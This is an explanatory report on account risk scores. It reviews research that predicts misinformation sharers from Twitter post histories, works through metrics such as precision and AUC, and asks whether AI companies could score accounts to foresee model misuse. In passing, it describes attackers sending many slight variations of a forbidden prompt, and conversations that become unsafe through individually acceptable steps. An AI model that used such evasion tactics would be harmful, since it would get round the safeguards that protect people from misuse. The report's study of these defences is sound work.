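# Predicting who will spread misinformation from past posts, and whether account risk scores can flag future misuse of AI

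## What an account risk score is and what it is asked to predict

An account risk score is a number that estimates how likely the holder of an online account is to do a specified thing in the future. Misinformation researchers have built such scores for social media. They take everything an account has posted up to a chosen moment (its post history) and feed it to a classifier, a program that learns from examples to sort cases into groups. The classifier estimates whether the account will later share material from unreliable news sources. Mu and Aletras (2020), in *Identifying Twitter users who repost unreliable news sources with linguistic information*, tried this on 6,266 Twitter accounts, hoping to identify the sharers "before they actually do it". A press release from their university, Sheffield, titled *AI can predict Twitter users likely to spread disinformation*, suggested that the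 findings could help social media companies tackle the spread of disinformation.

Companies that run AI models face a problem that looks similar. Some users want help with fraud, malware or violence, and the companies hold a history for many of those accounts. Could an AI company use a score of this kind, or the method behind it, to predict which users are likely to misuse a model?

### Building a score

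The first step is to choose which accounts to study. This choice limits the rest of the work because a classifier can learn only the differences among the accounts in its training data. Mu and Aletras collected people who had retweeted at least one news outlet. Their data excludes people who never share news, so the study does not test the score on them. An AI company would have to make a similar choice, for example between including all its accounts and including only those its filters had already flagged.

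Next, the researcher cuts each history at some date and discards everything after it. If the history still includes the act being predicted, the classifier is only recognising something that has already happened. Mu and Aletras cut each account's history at its first repost of any news source, reliable or not. A researcher could instead pick a calendar date and predict what happens in the following six months, which is closer to the position of a company that has to decide today.

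Researchers then convert the remaining history into numbers called features. The simplest text features are counts of words and short phrases. Others measure how much of a person's vocabulary falls into ready-made categories, such as words about emotion. Newer methods use a pretrained language model to turn the text into a long list of numbers. Features can also come from behaviour. *Approaches to Identify Vulnerabilities to Misinformation* (Boonprakong, Tag and Dingler, 2022) describes work that combines explicit features, such as the number of posts and followers, with implicit ones, such as age, gender and personality. The implicit features are often guesses, and any errors in them carry over into the score.

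Every account also needs a label, the recorded outcome that the classifier learns to predict. Mu and Aletras labeled an account unreliable if it had reposted listed unreliable sources at least three times. An AI company's label might be "we banned this account". These labels only approximate the outcomes people care about (deceiving the public, or causing harm), but they are the only outcomes the classifier is trained on.

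Training adjusts the classifier until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible. A flexible classifier can do this by memorising the training accounts, so researchers test it on accounts they held back. Mu and Aletras trained on 70% of their accounts, used 10% to tune the settings and tested on the remaining 20%. This kind of test measures how well the score works on accounts it has not seen from the same collection, but not how well it would work next year or on another service.

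Finally, someone sets a threshold, the score above which the system flags an account, and decides what a flag leads to. The threshold should depend on that consequence. A company might tolerate many mistaken flags if a flag only prompts a closer look by a reviewer. It should tolerate far fewer if a flag leads to a ban, and fewer still if it leads to a referral, which is a report to the police or another authority.

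### Measuring how well it works

Suppose a company scores 100 accounts, waits a year, and finds that 20 of them did what the score was meant to predict. The base rate, the share of all accounts that offend, is 20%.

| | Later offended | Did not offend | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 15 | 8 | 23 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 72 | 77 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

Sensitivity, which many papers call recall, is the share of future offenders that the score flags, here 15 out of 20, or 75%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless accounts that it flags, here 8 out of 80, or 10%. Specificity is one minus the false positive rate, or 90%. Precision is the share of flagged accounts that belong to future offenders, here 15 out of 23, or about 65%. The other 8 flagged users, roughly one in three, had done nothing and were not going to.

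Precision matters most to a person who has been flagged, and it depends on the base rate. When offenders are rarer, precision falls even if sensitivity and the false positive rate stay the same.

All these numbers are for a single threshold. If the company lowers it, it might catch 18 of the 20 offenders but also flag 24 harmless accounts, which raises sensitivity to 90% and lowers precision to 43%. The AUC (area under the curve) does not depend on a single threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen offender scores higher than a randomly chosen non-offender. Here there are 20 × 80 = 1,600 such pairs, and if the offender has the higher score in 1,408 of them, the AUC is 0.88. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The AUC averages over all thresholds, including ones that no company would use, so a score with a high AUC can still have poor precision at the threshold a company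 picks.

Many misinformation studies report macro F1 instead. The F1 of a group is the harmonic mean of precision and recall for that group:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is 0.70 for the offenders in the table and 0.92 for the non-offenders, where precision is 72/77 and recall is 72/80. Macro F1 is the unweighted average of the two, 0.81. Averaging this way keeps good results on the larger group from hiding failure on the smaller one. A classifier that calls every account harmless would be right about 80 accounts in 100, but its macro F1 would be only 0.44.

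The University of Sheffield press release gives 79.7% as the rate at which the algorithm can "accurately predict" who will share unreliable sources, but in the paper 79.7 is the macro F1 score. Accuracy and macro F1 are close when the sample is split almost evenly between the two groups, but they can differ widely when one group is rare.

### Predicting, detecting and punishing

Prediction, in the strict sense, means estimating whether an account with no history of misuse will later misuse a model. Detection means noticing misuse as it happens, and punishment comes afterwards. Most of what AI companies have publicly described is detection or punishment.

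*Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) describes most safety mechanisms as judging each prompt and response in isolation, so a conversation can become unsafe through a series of individually acceptable steps. When a filter flags something, it usually acts immediately. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, says in *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals* that it typically warns the user or blocks the response, and only rarely bans the account. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, can also add instructions in the middle of a conversation if a user appears to be generating spam or malware, according to its *Building safeguards for Claude*.

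Companies have started to look across longer stretches of activity. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) acknowledges that a message may seem harmless alone while a pattern across conversations suggests something worse. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of an attacker who sends hundreds of slight variations of one forbidden prompt, hoping one gets through. It adds that espionage and extortion campaigns may only surface when the company's classifiers can examine many requests together. Using an account's history this way may stop a campaign early, but it is still detection because the attack has already begun.

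OpenAI also considers earlier and repeated violations when it chooses an enforcement action, according to its *Transparency & content moderation*. Anthropic's *Preventing and monitoring model misuse*, an older, undated statement, describes metrics on rule-breaking customers, with thresholds that trigger automated action or human review. These metrics resemble an account risk score, but they are based on violations the company has already recorded, so they could not predict a first offence.

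The highest level of review comes closer to prediction. When OpenAI's systems flag an account, trained staff assess, among other things, whether the user may carry out an act of violence, and OpenAI notifies the police when it sees an imminent and credible risk to others. Staff make this forecast about an act outside the product after a detector has picked out the conversation, which is very different from ranking every account by its chance of future misuse.

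The closest public example of a company scoring whole accounts is OpenAI's age prediction. *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) describes a model that estimates whether a ChatGPT account belongs to someone under 18, using signals such as the account's age, its usual hours of activity and its patterns of use over time. OpenAI's current help page, *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, also lists the general topics a user discusses. An AI company can therefore run a classifier over account histories and attach consequences to the result. But age is a fact about the present, so it can be checked. An adult wrongly placed in the teenage version can regain full access by sending a selfie or an identity document to an outside firm. A user wrongly flagged as a future fraudster has no such proof to offer, and the company has no quick way to learn that it was wrong.

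A provider can also act before any misuse, without reading an account's history, by vetting people before giving them access. OpenAI does this with Daybreak, a programme that gives approved users fuller access to cybersecurity capabilities. OpenAI weighs the applicant's identity, intended use and other signs of trust and risk. This kind of vetting restricts a dangerous capability without affecting everyone else's ordinary use.

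### Misinformation, disinformation and AI misuse

The behaviour to be predicted also needs a definition, and research on social media has never fully settled on one. The European Commission's *Online disinformation* makes the usual distinction, which is based on intent. Disinformation is false or misleading content that someone spreads on purpose, to deceive people or to gain financially or politically, and it may harm the public. Misinformation is also false or misleading and can still cause harm, but the person who shares it doesn't mean any.

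Not all researchers use the words this way. *A survey of expert views on misinformation* asked 150 academics, and 43% preferred the definition "false and misleading information", which doesn't mention intent, while 30% preferred the same definition with "spread unintentionally" added. Even when people agree on the distinction, it is hard to apply. *Defining Disinformation across EU and VLOP Policies* (2024), from the European Digital Media Observatory (EDMO), calls it "challenging, if not impossible" in many cases to tell deliberate deception from inadvertent deception. A repost looks the same whether or not the person who shared it believed the story. This is one reason classification studies tend to base their labels on low-credibility sources, meaning outlets or accounts that raters have listed as often publishing false or misleading material, and not on motive.

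AI misuse here means using an AI product to cause or prepare harm in breach of the product's rules. OpenAI's rules cover threats, harassment, terrorism, weapons development, illicit activity, destruction of property or systems, and attempts to get around its safeguards. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* sorts malicious use into criminal activity, influence and manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical risks. Only influence and manipulation has much in common with sharing misinformation, and even there the overlap is limited, since reposting a false story out of conviction is quite different from running fifty fake personas.

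Intent is harder to leave out when predicting AI misuse than when predicting the spread of misinformation, because a security engineer and a criminal may ask for the same piece of code. Misuse also takes many forms. There is no obvious reason for a romance scammer's history to resemble that of someone planning an attack, so a single "misuse" score may have to cover several unrelated patterns.

### What a platform sees and what an AI company sees

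Published misinformation classifiers mostly use data that outsiders can collect, such as public posts, follower counts and reshares. X, formerly Twitter, also processes direct messages, payment information, location, log data and inferences about the user for safety and abuse prevention, according to its *Data processing legal bases*. Academic results may therefore understate what a platform could do with its own records.

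An AI company has different data about a person than a social media platform does. Under its *US privacy policy*, OpenAI collects prompts, uploaded files, images and audio, payment details and transaction history, device identifiers, IP address and approximate location, and information from security partners. It states that it monitors content to prevent misuse. Most of this data is private. People write posts for an audience, but they write prompts to get help with something, and a prompt may describe a plan its author would never publish. In that respect, prompts are closer to private messages. Boonprakong and colleagues found little or no research on identifying misinformation-prone users of messaging services, largely because the data are so hard to get.

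The AI company lacks some information too. It has little equivalent of the follower network or reshare history, and it often can't see the outcome. Anyone can count reposts on a platform, but if a user writes a scam email with the company's AI, the theft happens outside the company's systems.

Then there are the users whose histories are short, split up or missing:

- Business customers who build their own products on Claude choose whether to pass user identifiers to the company, as Anthropic's *API safeguards tools* explains, and Anthropic advises them to scramble the identifiers first. Without them, one customer account may stand for a great many people.
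- Some organisations have agreements under which Anthropic keeps no prompts or outputs. Since June 2026 Anthropic has required 30 days of retention for its most capable models, with exceptions for some customers, because certain attacks only show up across many requests. A month is still a short history.
- Consumers can delete their chats, which then leave Anthropic's storage within 30 days. If its systems have flagged a chat as a violation, however, the company may keep the text for up to two years and the safety classification scores for up to seven, according to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* The number can outlast the conversation that produced it by five years, and by then nobody can go back and check it against the text.

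### Carrying over the score, or carrying over the method

The opening question has two forms, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

A company could take the score itself, learned from social media posts, and apply it to the same people as AI users. It would first have to match AI accounts to social media accounts, which is easy for some people and impossible for others. It would then need a study that follows the same people across both services and finds that those with high scores misuse AI more often than comparable people with low ones. A classifier's accuracy at predicting reposts is no substitute for that study. There is some reason to expect a weak link. *A survey of expert views on misinformation* found that 96% of the experts agreed that partisanship is a key reason why people share misinformation, and partisanship has no obvious connection with card fraud or malware.

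Alternatively, the company could train a new score on its own users' histories, as misinformation researchers did with posts, without using any tweets. The social media studies would then serve only as evidence that histories can hold some information about later conduct, and the score would have to be tested on AI accounts. That test would need enough confirmed cases of misuse to learn from, histories that end before the first violation, and a trial on a later period at the true base rate. It would also need a comparison with the detectors the company already runs, because a score that flags people a week before an ordinary filter would have caught them may not be worth the false alarms. Outsiders can do little of this, since the companies hold both the prompts and the enforcement records.

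Old tweets might turn out to be useless for predicting who will write malware, while a few months of prompts from the same person might be quite informative.

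## Classifiers trained on post histories and tested on balanced samples

Mu and Aletras described their task as new. Earlier researchers had mostly tried to judge whether a claim, an article or a news site was trustworthy. Mu and Aletras wanted to classify people instead, using only what each person had written before reposting any news. Later studies have often been less strict about excluding posts written after that point.

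### How Mu and Aletras built their sample

They started with a published list of 424 English-language news accounts on Twitter and dropped the satirical ones, such as The Onion. That left 251 reliable sources, including the BBC and Reuters, and 159 unreliable ones, including Infowars. They then found about 15,000 people who had recently retweeted at least one of these sources, and downloaded their timelines.

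Mu and Aletras put anyone with three or more reposts from unreliable sources in the unreliable group, even if that person had also reposted reliable ones. The reliable group had reposted only reliable sources. They also checked the links posted by people in the reliable group and removed anyone who had linked to an unreliable site. This left 2,798 unreliable users and 3,468 reliable ones. The near-even split comes from how they collected the accounts and may not match the mix on Twitter.

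The histories contain only each user's own tweets, not retweets. They are short, with a median of 71 tweets in the unreliable group and 116 in the reliable group.

Even here, "before" needs some qualification. The cut-off falls at each person's first news retweet, which the researchers could only find by looking back. A platform making predictions today doesn't know who is about to retweet news for the first time, or who never will. Also, Mu and Aletras describe checking links only for the reliable group. Someone in the unreliable group may already have linked to Infowars in a tweet of their own, and that tweet would still be in their history. (The preprocessing replaced the link with a generic marker, but kept the words around it.)

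### Word counts and BERT

The simplest method was a bag of words, a record of which words and two-word phrases an account uses and how often, ignoring their order. Mu and Aletras gave more weight to words that few accounts use, then fed the weighted counts to a support vector machine, a standard method for finding the boundary that best separates two groups. They also tried 200 ready-made topics (clusters of related words) and 93 categories from LIWC, a dictionary that sorts words under headings such as religion, money or negative emotion.

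BERT, by contrast, is a language model trained to fill in hidden words in text from books and Wikipedia. This training gives it a good deal of information about how words are used together, and researchers can then adapt it to a new task with a few thousand examples.

| Method | Macro F1 |
|---|---|
| Word categories (LIWC) | 69.6 |
| Topics | 71.2 |
| Bag of words | 75.8 |
| All three combined | 75.9 |
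| BERT, first 512 word pieces only | 79.7 |
| BERT, whole history in chunks | 78.9 |

BERT beat the best word-count model by about four points, which means it put about 50 more of the roughly 1,250 people in the test set in the right group. Word counts could capture most of the information that BERT could find in these histories.

BERT can only take in 512 word pieces (words or parts of words) at a time. One version used only the first 512 in each user's history, while another split the whole history into chunks and averaged the results. The first version did at least as well, which Mu and Aletras took as a sign that a small amount of text is enough. They may be right, but the comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because the median history in the unreliable group was only 657 words long. For many of these users, the first 512 word pieces probably covered more than half of their history.

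If the finding holds, an AI company might need only a few weeks of prompts to produce a score. But a classifier that gains nothing from a longer history is probably picking up what people habitually talk about rather than a gradual change that leads up to the act.

### Misinformation or an interest in politics?

Mu and Aletras found that people who would later repost unreliable sources were more likely to use words such as "war", "government", "truth", "liberal", "Israel", "Islam" and "MSM" (mainstream media). The topic most strongly linked to them covered religion and political ideology. People in the reliable group wrote more about school, food, clothes, birthdays and being tired, and used words like "gonna", "excited", "mom" and "mood".

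Each of these signs is weak on its own, but the classifier combines a large number of them. The correlation for the religion and ideology topic is 0.24, which corresponds to about 6% of the variation between the groups, and the correlation for "school" is 0.15.

It isn't clear what the hints indicate. One group talks about politics and the other about daily life, so a classifier could score quite well by recognising an interest in politics. The groups may also differ in age. The reliable group's topics include calculus, worksheets and naps, which suggests many students, but the study has no data on age and can't separate its effect from that of political interest. Mu and Aletras suggest that ideologically polarised people may be more receptive to disinformation. They also suggest that some users who later reposted unreliable sites may already have been reading them, in which case the classifier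 would be recognising an existing habit.

A better test would compare people who tweet about politics equally often, some of whom later share unreliable sources while others share BBC stories. A score that still distinguished the two groups would be measuring something closer to a tendency to share misinformation.

An AI company could run into the same problem. Suppose it trained a classifier to distinguish accounts it had banned for writing malware from randomly chosen users. The classifier might mostly learn to recognise people who talk about computer security. The company would need to compare the banned accounts with those of security professionals who had never broken its rules, the people it would least want to flag by mistake.

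### Who the classifier missed

BERT misclassified only four of the 454 unreliable users who had never retweeted a reliable source. The unreliable users it missed were mostly people who shared both reliable and unreliable sources. They went on to retweet reliable sources 40 times on average, compared with 31 across the whole dataset, and Mu and Aletras think they probably discuss the same subjects as reliable users.

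The 454 people seem to be a count over the whole dataset, and only a fifth of the accounts were in the test set. If the four errors all come from the test set, they are four out of about 90 people, not four out of 454. The miss rate is then closer to 4% than to the under 1% that the full count would give, which is still very low.

Mixed sharers make up 2,344 of the 2,798 unreliable users, or 84%. BERT's recall averaged just under 80% across the reliable and unreliable groups. If its recall was about the same for the unreliable group alone, it missed nearly a quarter of the mixed sharers. So the classifier is excellent at finding people who share only unreliable sources, but a good deal worse at finding the more common users who share both kinds. Goel, Green and colleagues point out in *Using co-sharing to identify use of mainstream news for promoting potentially misleading narratives* that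 people can use true articles to support a misleading story, so even someone who shares only reliable outlets may not be harmless.

BERT also raised more false alarms about reliable users who had written only 10 to 60 tweets. A new customer of an AI company would be in the same position, with little history.

### Who was missing from the sample

The study includes only people who repost news. It also excludes anyone with one or two reposts from unreliable sources, which was too few for the unreliable group and too many for the reliable one. Leaving out these borderline cases makes the two groups easier to tell apart, but a platform would have to score them along with everyone else.

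Mu and Aletras also removed every account with more than 3,200 tweets, because Twitter wouldn't let them download more than that. This excluded many of the busiest accounts. Számely, Galeazzi and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-access online social media metrics can foster the identification of misinformation sharing users*, studied 1.67 million Twitter users and found that those who shared the least credible news posted a median of 3.26 tweets a day, against 1.94 for those who shared the most credible. At 3.26 a day, an account passes 3,200 tweets in under three years, and the median account in that group was almost nine years old. A typical account from either group would have had too many tweets for Mu and Aletras's sample, which must lean towards newer and quieter accounts. It is unknown how well the classifier would do on people who post all day, who probably account for a large share of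 the misinformation that others see.

### The PAN 2020 competition

PAN is a long-running series of competitions in text forensics. PAN's *Profiling Fake News Spreaders on Twitter 2020* (2020) asked teams to decide from a Twitter feed whether its author is "keen to be a spreader of fake news". Sixty-six teams submitted software, which the organisers ran on accounts whose labels they had kept secret.

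*Overview of the 8th Author Profiling Task at PAN 2020* (Rangel, Giachanou and colleagues, 2020) describes how the organisers chose the accounts. They searched Twitter for stories that fact-checking sites such as PolitiFact and Snopes had rated false, and read the results by hand so that a tweet warning about a story didn't count as spreading it. A user who had shared at least one false story counted as a spreader. The organisers kept the spreaders who had shared the most false stories and added an equal number of users who weren't known to have shared any. English and Spanish each had 500 accounts, 300 for training and 200 for testing. For each account the teams got the last 100 tweets, minus any about the false stories.

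| Entry | English accuracy | Spanish accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Buda and Bolonyai (joint winners) | 75.0% | 80.5% |
| Pizarro (joint winner) | 73.5% | 82.0% |
| Median of all entries | 68.5% | 74.5% |
| Random guessing | 51.0% | 50.0% |

Both winning entries relied on counts of short sequences of words or characters. Pizarro fed these counts to a support vector machine. Buda and Bolonyai used logistic regression, a simple statistical method, to combine five classifiers, one of which was based on features such as average tweet length. Neural networks generally did worse, perhaps because 300 accounts is a small training set.

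The test sets are also small. With 200 accounts, an accuracy of 75% has a margin of sampling error of about six points either way, so the order of the top teams is weak evidence of which classifier is better.

Vogel and Meghana (2020), in *Fake News Spreader Detection on Twitter using Character N-Grams*, tied for third place but wrote that it was difficult to separate the two groups solidly. Their tests on the 90 accounts per language they had set aside for tuning gave too optimistic an estimate of accuracy. Their models were right 78% of the time in English and 87% in Spanish on those accounts, but 73% and 79% on the organisers' hidden accounts.

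Rangel and colleagues also pooled the errors of all the teams. In English, the entries wrongly flagged 35.5% of users who had shared no false stories and missed 30% of the spreaders. In Spanish, they wrongly flagged 20% and missed 35%. These are poor results, because the task compared some of the heaviest sharers with people who had no known false stories, which should have made the two groups easier to tell apart. The organisers warned that such errors could have ethical and legal consequences for the people concerned.

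As in Mu and Aletras's data, the users who stuck to real news look more sociable. Vogel and Meghana counted 5,628 mentions of other users in this group's English training tweets and 2,279 in the spreaders'. The real-news group also used about three times as many emojis. A classifier that relied on this would be more likely to label people who don't chat much as spreaders.

PAN's task is profiling rather than forecasting, despite the word "keen". A forecast needs a history that ends before the act. *The Text Classification Pipeline* (2025), a survey of the field, describes the PAN label as recording whether the author has shared fake news in the past. The input is the author's latest 100 tweets, many of which may have been posted after the false story. Removing the tweets about the known false stories prevents a classifier from spotting the act, but the remaining tweets can still show the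 same habit. For example, one of the spreaders' tweets that Vogel and Meghana print is a gossip headline about Beyoncé's prenuptial agreement. The entries show that people who have shared false stories write somewhat differently from people who haven't, but they can't show that the difference was there beforehand.

### Where accuracy stands now

Scores on the PAN data have moved little since 2020. In *Graph Neural Networks for Antisocial Behavior Detection on Twitter*, Toshevska, Kalajdziski and Gievska (2023) tested three relatives of BERT on the 200 English test accounts. DistilRoBERTa scored 80%, five points above the 2020 winner. RoBERTa, the larger model it was compressed from, scored 72%, as did the third model. Five points amount to ten accounts, and there is no obvious reason for a compressed copy to outperform the original, so luck may explain part of the gain. Three networks that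 linked users, tweets and words in a graph scored between 54% and 56%, barely better than guessing.

Entries from 2020 hold the top five places on ODESIA's undated online leaderboard, *Profiling fake news spreaders*, and Pizarro's is first with 82%. ODESIA relies on researchers to submit their results, so the leaderboard may be missing better ones.

The evidence on large language models is mostly indirect. *Beyond Memorization* (2023) tested GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, on an earlier PAN task, which was to guess a Twitter user's gender from 100 tweets. GPT-4 did very well without any training on that dataset. Guessing gender is a different problem from predicting what someone will share next year, but the result suggests that these models can infer a lot about a person from ordinary posts.

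*Prompt-based Personality Profiling* (2024) reported that simpler classifiers trained on labeled examples still dominated this kind of work. A whole user profile could be too long for a language model's input, and processing that much text was slow and expensive even when it fit. Length is much less of an obstacle for the models of 2026, so the 2020 scores aren't necessarily the best achievable. But if two people have written much the same things and only one later shares a false story, no model can predict which one from their posts.

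Recent research has moved towards other kinds of data. *SMSD* (Siddique, Bewong and colleagues, November 2026) presents a detector that combines a user's profile, writing style, posting rhythm, contacts and conversations. The study used 24,340 Twitter accounts that had discussed fact-checked claims about COVID-19, training the detector on people who joined the discussion early and testing it on those who joined later. When the label was "more than half of this user's tweets contain false claims", the AUC was 0.93 and precision was 82%. When the label was changed to leave out people who were questioning or debunking the claims, the AUC fell to 0.86 and precision to 69%, so about three in ten flagged users were not spreaders under the stricter label.

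The AUC of 0.93 can't be fairly compared with the much lower scores in earlier studies, because the input includes the conversations around the false claims. The model therefore has evidence of the behaviour while it is going on, which makes this closer to detection than to prediction. Siddique and colleagues also looked at how early their system works. Under the original label, it found 43% of spreaders in the earliest stretch of the data, where an older method found none. Three out of seven is also 43%, so the group may have been tiny. They leave large language models to future work.

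Verdolotti, Luceri and Giordano (2026), in *Predicting, Evaluating, and Explaining Top Misinformation Spreaders via Archetypal User Behavior*, ignore the language of posts and rank accounts by what they do. One of their scores counts how many low-credibility posts a user has reshared. Another gives more credit to users who reshare such posts before many others do. They found that the accounts responsible for the most misinformation are mainly people whose own posts repeatedly go viral, while habitual resharers become more common further down the ranking. A platform could use such a ranking to decide which accounts to watch, but the resharing scores need a record of earlier low-credibility posts, and a user who has never shared one scores zero.

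## Tests on later periods, other definitions and other communities

Mu and Aletras tested their classifier on held-back accounts from a single collection. A company would have to use a score in harder conditions, because next year's users will be partly different people discussing different things, and the behaviour the company worries about may have changed too. Several groups of researchers have tested how accurate predictions remain after changes like these. Some used what people had written, while others used only counts of what each account had done before.

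### Two years later, with a new definition of sharing

In *Empowering Fake-News Mitigation*, Schoenmueller, Blanchard and Johar (2022) compared 1,820 random Twitter users with 1,727 who had shared at least one of 66 articles that the fact-checking site Snopes had identified as false between 2015 and 2017. They downloaded up to 3,200 of each person's latest tweets and removed the retweets. They measured how much of the person's vocabulary fell into categories such as anger, religion and power, and used a pretrained tool to estimate personality traits. They also recorded background facts such as age, gender, number of tweets a day, and which news outlets and political accounts the person followed.

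They took the latest tweets, so many of those tweets may have come after the false article. Like the PAN teams, they were profiling people who had already shared something.

Their best model, which combined many small decision trees, had an AUC of 0.92 on the fifth of users they had held back. Two years later, they collected a new sample and redefined a sharer as anyone who had linked to a publisher on a list of fake-news sites. On this sample, the AUC was 0.85.

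That is a small drop, considering that the period, the definition and the way of finding users had all changed. But the new sample had only 414 users, 35 of whom were sharers. With so few sharers, two or three unusual people can move the AUC a lot. A standard formula, from Hanley and McNeil, estimates the uncertainty:

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (m − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / mn

Here SE is the standard error, A is the AUC (0.8463 before rounding), m is the number of sharers (35) and n is the number of non-sharers (379). Q₁ is the chance that two random sharers both outscore the same non-sharer, which the formula approximates as A/(2 − A). Q₂ is the chance that one sharer outscores two random non-sharers, approximated as 2A²/(1 + A). The standard error is 0.042, which gives a 95% interval of about 0.76 to 0.93. The model may therefore have lost anywhere from none to more than a third of its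 advantage over guessing in two years.

The model classified 335 of the 414 users in the later sample correctly, an accuracy of 80.9%. Only 35 of the 414 were sharers, so labeling everyone a non-sharer would have been 91.5% accurate. That comparison is a little unfair, because Schoenmueller and colleagues chose a threshold to weight sensitivity and specificity equally, not to maximize accuracy. But the accuracy figure implies that precision was at most 31%. If the model caught all 35 sharers, its 79 mistakes were all false alarms, so 35 of the 114 people it flagged were sharers. If it missed any sharers, precision was lower.

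It is also unclear how much the writing contributed. In the later sample, the AUC was 0.82 with the language measures alone, 0.81 with the background facts alone and 0.85 with both. With logistic regression in place of the trees, adding the language measures to the background facts raised the AUC from 0.84 to 0.91 on the held-back users but lowered it from 0.76 to 0.75 two years later. The later sample had only 35 sharers, so these later differences are weak evidence.

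Another reason to be careful about the language measures is that the clearest sign of a sharer, the use of words about power, barely separates people who spread false stories from people who debunk them. Sharers used these words more than random users did by 0.94 standard deviations, but more than people who had shared Snopes's fact-checks of the same articles by only 0.13. A score that relied heavily on such words would flag many people in both groups.

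Schoenmueller and colleagues returned to their original users five years later. About three-quarters of the accounts were still accessible in both the sharing and random groups. The people who had shared a Snopes-debunked article still mentioned fake-news outlets more often, on average, than the other groups did, which is some evidence of a lasting habit. However, the researchers again downloaded each user's latest 3,200 tweets. For anyone who posts less than about twice a day, those can reach back more than five years, so some of the "later" tweets may be the same ones collected originally.

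### The accounts behind most of the sharing

DeVerna, Aiyappa and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying and characterizing superspreaders of low-credibility content on Twitter*, ran a cleaner test on a later period. They took a 10% sample of all public tweets from January to October 2020 and kept those that linked to any of 738 low-credibility sources. They used only the tweets from January and February to rank the 47,012 accounts that had posted at least one such link. They then checked which of these accounts drew the most retweets for such links over the next eight months.

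One of DeVerna and colleagues' rankings used the h-index, a measure invented for scientists. A scientist has an h-index of 10 if 10 of their papers have at least 10 citations each, but not 11 with at least 11. The ranking counted posts linking to low-credibility sources instead of papers, and retweets instead of citations. For example, if an account has five such posts, with 50, 20, 4, 3 and 1 retweets, its h-index is 3, because at least three posts have three or more retweets but fewer than four have four or more. An account with only one such post has an h-index of 1, even if 10,000 people retweeted it. A high score therefore requires many posts linking to low-credibility sources, each with many retweets.

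The ten accounts with the highest h-index in January and February drew 34.6% of all retweets of low-credibility links from March to October. Ranking accounts by their total retweets for such links did almost as well, with the top ten drawing 34.3%. The top ten in a perfect ranking, made with knowledge of those eight months, drew 38.1%. The top 1,000 accounts drew 73% to 78% under the first two rankings and 81% under the perfect one.

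Other information about the accounts was much less useful. Removing the ten accounts with the most followers would have eliminated almost none of the low-credibility retweets. A score for how likely an account was to be automated did even worse, with most of those retweets remaining after more than 2,000 removals. A company might well have built a risk score on either measure, since both were reasonable guesses about who spreads misinformation.

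About 13% of the later retweets went to accounts that had posted no low-credibility links in January and February, so neither the h-index nor any other ranking based on those months could have found them. Some of these accounts may have posted links that the 10% sample missed. The test also credits each retweet to the person who wrote the original post, so it does not count people who spread misinformation by retweeting others.

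DeVerna and colleagues downloaded all the posts from those of the top 181 accounts by h-index that were still active. For the median account, only 7% of links went to low-credibility sources, so banning it would remove about 13 other links for every low-credibility one. The mean was 22%, because a minority of accounts had a much higher share. These figures leave out the accounts that Twitter had already suspended, which may have had higher shares.

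Ten accounts can matter this much because a very small share of accounts spreads most of the misinformation. In *Supersharers of fake news on Twitter*, Baribi-Bartov, Swire-Thompson and Grinberg (2024) matched Twitter accounts to US voter records by name and location, which gave them a panel of 664,391 registered voters. Between August and November 2020, 2,107 of these people (0.3%), whom the researchers call supersharers, posted 80% of the panel's links to fake-news sources. The supersharers were 58 years old on average, and 59% were women. They posted mostly by retweeting, and at most about 7% of them seemed to be bots.

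DeVerna and colleagues counted the retweets an account received, whereas Baribi-Bartov and colleagues counted the links a person posted, so the latter measure includes people who only share other people's content. It was also fairly stable over time. In the *Supplementary Materials for Supersharers of fake news on Twitter* (2024), the researchers applied the same 80% rule to August alone and identified 1,639 people who together posted 80% of that month's fake-news links. Suspending them at that point would have removed 66.8% of the fake-news links that the panel posted from September to November.

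In the supplement, the researchers also tested a cruder rule, a limit of 50 retweets a day on any subject. It would have affected 88% of supersharers at some point, but also 48% of the people who posted the most links to ordinary political news. Heavy use of a platform is a much less specific sign of a supersharer than repeatedly linking to fake-news sites, so it matters which past acts a company counts.

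An AI company can't assume that misuse of its products is as concentrated as fake-news sharing. Even on Twitter, fake-news sharing was more concentrated than 99% of the other topics that Baribi-Bartov and colleagues found in the panel's tweets. These figures also measure volume, which suits misinformation because more links do more damage. Volume might be a fair measure of harm from spam or phishing too, but it would be a poor one for planned violence, where a single user with no record could matter more than all the repeat offenders.

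### From politics and climate to COVID-19

In all of this work, the later behaviour was much the same as the earlier behaviour. A company might also hope that breaking one rule predicts breaking a different one later.

The arrival of COVID-19 in early 2020 let researchers test whether past misinformation on other topics predicts misinformation on a new one, since nobody could already have a record of spreading false claims about the disease. In *Understanding the Humans Behind Online Misinformation*, Chandra, Mattapalli and De Choudhury (2023) used language models to label tweets about COVID-19, politics and climate change as misinformation or not. They matched each of 2,969 users who had often posted misinformation about politics or climate with a user who hadn't but who tweeted about as much.

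Of the earlier sharers, 2,075 (70%) became COVID-19 misinformation sharers, compared with 463 (16%) of the matched users. To count as one, a user had to post at least five tweets containing COVID-19 misinformation, and these had to make up at least 15% of the user's tweets about the disease. The habit therefore carried over to a new subject, but more weakly. During the pandemic, the earlier sharers posted about 11 times as much misinformation on the old subjects as the matched users, relative to all their tweets, but only about four times as much on COVID-19.

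The 70% would be much lower on Twitter as a whole. Before the matching, the researchers had drawn equal numbers of COVID-19 misinformation sharers and other users, but sharers were only 2.2% of users in their full data. In the matched sample, 82% of the people who became COVID-19 misinformation sharers had the earlier history, as did 26% of those who didn't. A rough correction applies these rates to 1,000 ordinary users, 22 of whom would become sharers. About 18 of the 22 would have the earlier history, but so would about 257 of the other 978. About 7% of people with the history would therefore become sharers, compared with fewer than 1% of people without it. People with the history would still be more than ten times as likely to become sharers, but more than 90% of those flagged for it would not.

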